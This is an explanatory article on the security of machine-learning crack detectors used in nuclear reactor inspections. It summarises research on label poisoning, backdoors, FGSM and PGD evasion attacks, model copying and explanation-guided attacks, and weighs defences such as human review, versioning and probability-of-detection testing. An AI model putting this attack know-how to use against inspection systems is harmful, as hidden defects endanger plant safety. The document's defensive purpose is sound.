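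*Knowledge-Driven Explainable AI for Automated Defect Detection in Nuclear Reactor Components* (Young, Zabalza and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches for defects using written rules instead of a trained network. After reducing the noise, the software compares each frame with the average of the previous ten and keeps the areas that differ strongly. It deletes small specks, then discards any remaining mark that is too small, too narrow, too faint, too uniform or outside the inspected surface. An engineer can look up which rule led to each result.

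The team had no labelled footage to test the software on, so experts chose the thresholds and adjusted them after looking at the results. The software found every defect listed in the inspection reports for 14 videos, but this wasn't an independent test because the team had also used those reports to set the thresholds. The team accepted extra false alarms to avoid missing defects, and engineers still make the final assessment.

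Poisoned labels can't affect fixed rules, but they could affect a model the project has since added. In October 2025, *Machine learning and knowledge driven approaches* reported that the partners had used automated inspection during a reactor outage. Engineers labelled the defects in the footage, and the team trained a convolutional network on those labels to find subtle marks that the rules may miss. The abstract claims robustness but mentions no test against attacks, and it lists more labelled data for "quantitative evaluation" as future work.

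Similar work covers other parts of power stations. *CNN-based automated approach to crack-feature detection in steam cycle components* applies a convolutional network to endoscope footage of boilers and superheaters, where stress and corrosion together cause cracks.

### Where such a system is exposed

Several people and programs handle inspection video before an engineer sees it. Software may remove duplicate frames, reduce noise and mask overexposed areas, so the processed images legitimately differ from the originals, and a hash of the camera file can't verify them. The owner needs to keep the original recording and be able to repeat the processing to check that it gives the same frames.

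The training labels are also vulnerable. Only a few specialists can tell a crack from a scratch in noisy footage, so one person's mistakes or deliberate changes can affect a large share of the data. Having a second specialist label the footage independently is therefore especially useful, though expensive.

Suppliers may provide the camera, the software and the model. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, a paper on networked sensors in the nuclear industry, warn that third-party products can contain deliberate or accidental weaknesses. They also note that strict validation protects a plant from faulty updates but can delay security fixes, a conflict that is particularly sharp in this industry.

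Keeping outsiders off the network doesn't stop insiders, who may have legitimate access to the images, labels or model. Sample and Eggers (2020) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that two-person rules used to control some of the risks that AI now reintroduces. A two-person rule could also apply to replacing a model or changing an alarm threshold.

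El-Khatib and Madani discuss false alarms as well as hidden faults. In one of their scenarios, false vibration readings force an unnecessary reactor shutdown, which costs the operator money without anyone entering the plant. A false crack detection could similarly prolong an outage. But their examples are hypothetical and mostly concern process sensors, not cameras. They also confuse the two meanings of "adversarial" when they credit Makhzani and colleagues with showing that altered inputs can mislead a model. The paper they cite, *Adversarial Autoencoders*, is about a relative of generative adversarial networks.

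### What Idaho National Laboratory concluded

Sample and Eggers give missed cracks in concrete as an example of what a corrupted model could cause, but describe no experiment on cracks. They name 19 ways in which AI systems can fail, including altered inputs, poisoned data, backdoors and compromised downloads. They write that all 19 had been demonstrated in academic settings, but that not all would work in an operating plant and none ranked above standard cyber security risks.

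Nuclear plants take ordinary cyber attacks very seriously, so that ranking doesn't mean the risk is small. Sample and Eggers don't explain how they arrived at the ranking, and it dates from December 2020, almost five years before Huo and colleagues published their backdoor in a weld-crack detector. However, that experiment gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to try such an attack.

No public report seems to document a real attack on a crack detector, in a nuclear plant or elsewhere. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack could easily pass for an ordinary error. If an inspection misses a crack and someone finds it two years later, the investigators will probably blame poor footage or a weak model. They can look for tampering only if the owner has kept the original images and the exact version of the model.

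In a later report from the laboratory, *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks*, Spirito, Kerby and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on data from a reactor simulator. From 27 values, such as pressures and temperatures, the networks had to recognise normal operation or one of 11 kinds of disturbance. The researchers then attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, and retrained them on equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. The table shows the networks' measured accuracy.

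| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.98% | 58.29% | 32.03% |
| Clean and FGSM examples | 87.98% | 74.02% | 37.64% |
| Clean and PGD examples | 87.63% | not stated | 38.42% |

Adversarial training recovered about 16 points of accuracy under FGSM attacks but only about 6 under PGD. Training on FGSM examples protected the network against PGD almost as well as training on PGD examples did, though neither protected it well. Accuracy on clean data didn't fall, perhaps because the retrained networks trained on twice as many examples.

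Even these results may be too favourable. In the published code, PGD starts each value at a random point in a range 0.1 wide and takes 500 steps of 0.0001, so a value that starts at one end can get no further than the middle, even if the other end would do more damage. The tests also measured overall accuracy, so they don't show how often the network mistook a disturbance for normal operation, an error that Spirito and colleagues say could be devastating. The data came from simulated sensors, so the percentages can't be applied to crack images.

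Spirito and colleagues also tested how easily someone could copy a model. They gave automatic model-building software part of the original data, along with the original model's answers. A copy built from 7,000 images of handwritten digits agreed with the original on 97.4% of 54,000 other images, but agreement was only 78.3% on pictures of clothing. An attacker could use such a copy as the substitute for a transfer attack. Spirito and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat training data as highly sensitive and restrict access to it.

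They also recommend checking data before training and keeping earlier versions of each model. If a model is compromised, the owner can go back to an earlier version and trace when the problem began. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing how the attack worked.

To counter backdoors, they advise retraining models continuously and monitoring the weights for unusual patterns. Retraining on clean images may not remove a backdoor, as the two-input model showed. If the new training data comes from the same corrupted source, retraining can renew the backdoor.

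In *Resilient Machine Learning*, Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on attacks and defences in the nuclear industry, including where attackers could threaten machine-learning systems. They argue that resilience tests should cover the data as well as the model. For a crack detector, that would mean auditing the labels and their sources and running PGD on the finished model.

### Is a person in the loop enough?

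Sample and Eggers recommend that people keep the power to override AI and make the final decision, especially where nuclear safety is involved. This is sensible, but people can catch a missed crack only if they also check the images in which the model found nothing.

This example compares three ways of organising the review. Suppose the model normally misses 5% of cracks, and an attack that leaves the cracks visible to a person raises this to 90%. A reviewer who sees only flagged images dismisses 5% of the real cracks in them. A reviewer who reads every image without the model's results misses 20% of cracks, but a crack counts as found if either the model or the reviewer reports it. A reviewer who reads every image with the results displayed dismisses 5% of the flagged cracks and overlooks 60% of the unflagged ones, because the model appears to have cleared those images.

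| Reviewer | Cracks missed normally | Cracks missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only flagged images | 9.8% | 90.5% |
| Reads every image with the model's results displayed | 7.8% | 54.5% |
| Reads every image before seeing the model's results | 1.0% | 18.0% |

These rates are invented, but there is evidence that people rely too much on a model's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to about 20%. The radiologists were reading mammograms rather than images of reactor parts, and they had to choose a category rather than find a crack, but the tasks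 are similar enough that inspectors may be prone to the same bias.

People also make mistakes without a model. In R&D World's article, Jahanshahi said recent testing had found that human involvement made crack identification less reliable, "even when identification should be easy". He used this to argue for automation, but it also means that a person's final check is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, particularly after hours of noisy video.

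Reading everything twice would cancel most of the time that the model saves. A compromise is to have people check a random sample of unflagged frames. If they check 5% of frames and a hidden crack appears in 20 of them, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a crack appears in only one photograph, the chance is 5%. Video therefore makes this check much more useful, provided the reviewer recognises the crack. The owner can test whether the reviewer does by occasionally inserting footage of known cracks without the model's marks and counting how many the reviewer finds.

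These safeguards do not help when the attacker covers the crack or convincingly replaces the original images, because the reviewer cannot see the crack.

### Probability of detection

Engineers measure the reliability of an inspection method by its probability of detection (POD), the chance that it finds a flaw of a given size. They inspect many specimens with known flaws, record which ones the method finds, and fit a curve. A common form is

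POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c · ln a))

where a is the size of the flaw and the test results determine b and c. Suppose a method finds half of all cracks 2 mm deep, and c is 3. It then finds 11% of cracks 1 mm deep, 89% at 4 mm and 90% at about 4.2 mm.

The last figure, the size at which the method finds 90% of flaws, is a common measure of performance. Because the test uses a limited number of specimens, engineers usually quote a somewhat larger size, at which they can be 95% confident that POD is at least 90%. A simple way to show this for one size is to find 29 out of 29 flaws of that size, since a method with a POD below 90% would do this less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). If each of the 14 tubesheet videos had supplied one independent test, the perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that POD was above about 81%.

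A probability of detection (POD) test can cover the whole inspection, including the camera, the model and the reviewer, and it can include dirt, noise and poor lighting. But it averages over conditions that arise by chance, whereas an attacker chooses them. Suppose a method has a POD of 94% for 5 mm cracks, and someone alters one image in 10,000 so that the model always misses the crack. The average POD falls by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the POD curve still describes the method accurately overall, but it gives about a 94% chance of detection for a crack that the model is certain to miss.

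Using more specimens doesn't solve this, because a test with 10,000 ordinary cracks would give a very precise curve but still contain no attacked images. An owner can measure a separate curve under attack, using a stated perturbation budget and the strongest attacks available. That curve would show which crack sizes are easiest to hide, but only for those attacks. The owner can't combine the two curves into one overall figure, because nobody knows how often an attack will happen.

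### Repeat inspections, ultrasound and safety margins

Many cracks grow slowly, so a crack missed in one inspection may be found in the next. Suppose inspectors look once a year at a crack that is 2 mm deep the first time and grows by 1 mm a year. With the POD curve above, their chances of missing it at 2, 3 and 4 mm are 50%, 23% and 11%. If the results are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is

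0.50 × 0.23 × 0.11 ≈ 1.3%

A single altered image would probably spoil only one of these inspections, but a backdoor could spoil all three if the trigger is present each time. A model trained to ignore hairline cracks will miss them every year until they grow. Comparing this year's original images with last year's could reveal the growth, especially if the comparison doesn't use the suspect model.

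Structural assessments add a safety margin. In a simple case, the intensity of the stress at the tip of a crack is

K = Y · σ · √(πa)

where σ is the stress in the part, a is the depth of the crack and Y depends on its shape. The crack becomes unstable when K reaches a limit set by the material. If engineers allow only half that limit, the largest acceptable crack is a quarter as deep as the critical one, because K grows with the square root of a. With a critical depth of 20 mm, they would repair anything above 5 mm.

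This margin absorbs moderate measurement errors. If an attack makes a 6 mm crack look like 4.5 mm, the part won't be repaired on time, but the crack is still far from critical. The margin also helps with missed cracks when the assessment assumes that the part contains the largest crack an inspection could plausibly have missed. But engineers take that size from the POD test. If that size is 5 mm and an attack hides a 15 mm crack, the assessment's assumption is false.

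A second physical method, such as ultrasound, gives better protection (see the section on comparing sensors). In some reactors, several specialists already interpret the ultrasonic scans of each pressure tube before they agree on a result. But software is entering this field too. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws in Nuclear Fuel* (Hammad, 2021) applies deep learning to ultrasonic scans of fuel channels. If the same supplier provides the camera and ultrasonic models, or the ultrasonic labels were copied from the camera inspection, one corrupted source can cause both models to miss a crack.

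The leak test that follows the tubesheet inspection is another independent check, and it doesn't use images. It reveals only defects that leak during the test, and fixing a defect at that stage probably costs more than if it had been found on video.

### When explanations help the attacker

Young and colleagues use rules partly because nuclear decisions must be traceable, and Sample and Eggers recommend explainable AI for nearly every kind of threat they list. An explanation can reveal that a model classified a part as sound because of a paint mark, which would alert a reviewer to a backdoor or a badly chosen training set. But the same information can show an attacker which features to change.

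In a Karlsruhe doctoral dissertation, *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) studied this risk in electricity networks by using explanations to plan evasion attacks, poison training data and copy models. He concludes that explanations reduce an attacker's uncertainty, and that attacks guided by them do more damage with fewer changes than unguided ones. Explanations help less when the attacker can't turn a change in the model's features into a realistic change in the real world, or when the model relies on many features instead of a few.

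Most of his experiments used network traffic and electrical signals. One used a camera system that reads the status of industrial equipment, which is closer to crack inspection. In that experiment, the attack guided by explanations succeeded on all three devices, but so did an attack that searched without them. The experiment shows that explanations can guide an attack on a vision system, but not that the attacker needed them.

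A heat map of the pixels most important to a crack detector may be of little use to an attacker if it only highlights the crack. It would be much more useful if it showed that the model also depended on a stain, a weld edge or a label on the part. An honest reviewer also benefits most from the map in that case, so hiding explanations from everyone would remove a good way to find this fault in the model.

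It is better to show the model's explanations to the people who review the inspection and restrict who else can see them. Sánchez Collado suggests studying this kind of selective disclosure, as well as explanations that are partly obscured or randomised. Randomised explanations seem a poor fit for nuclear work, because an auditor who repeats the analysis should get the same reason for the same decision.

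### Guidance from regulators and the IAEA

In 2020, Sample and Eggers found many cyber security standards but none that explicitly addressed the particular weaknesses of machine learning. They urged the US to work with other countries on rules and good practice. In 2023, Spirito and colleagues recommended more specifically that nuclear regulators extend cyber security guidelines to AI, require guidelines for protecting information, and require a risk assessment and a human factors study before a plant uses an AI system. The human factors study would be the natural place to test whether reviewers rely too much on a crack detector.

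In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They link the care a system needs to the consequences of a failure and to how much the system does without human involvement. If an engineer looks only at the frames a crack detector marks, the model alone decides that the surface in the unmarked frames is sound. An owner should take this into account when judging the detector's autonomy, even if it appears to have little.

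The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidance in 2018 on computer security for instrumentation and control systems at nuclear facilities, and in 2025 on managing such systems throughout their lives. El-Khatib and Madani draw on both. These documents deal with control systems in general, so an owner can use them to decide who may change a model or its data, but not which attacks a crack detector should withstand.

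The EU's AI Act emphasises transparency, traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems, a category that includes critical infrastructure such as energy networks. Sánchez Collado points out that meeting such requirements may mean sharing explanations with outside auditors and system integrators. No nuclear regulator seems to have published a required attack test for image-based crack detectors, with a perturbation budget and a maximum miss rate, so owners have to set those limits themselves.
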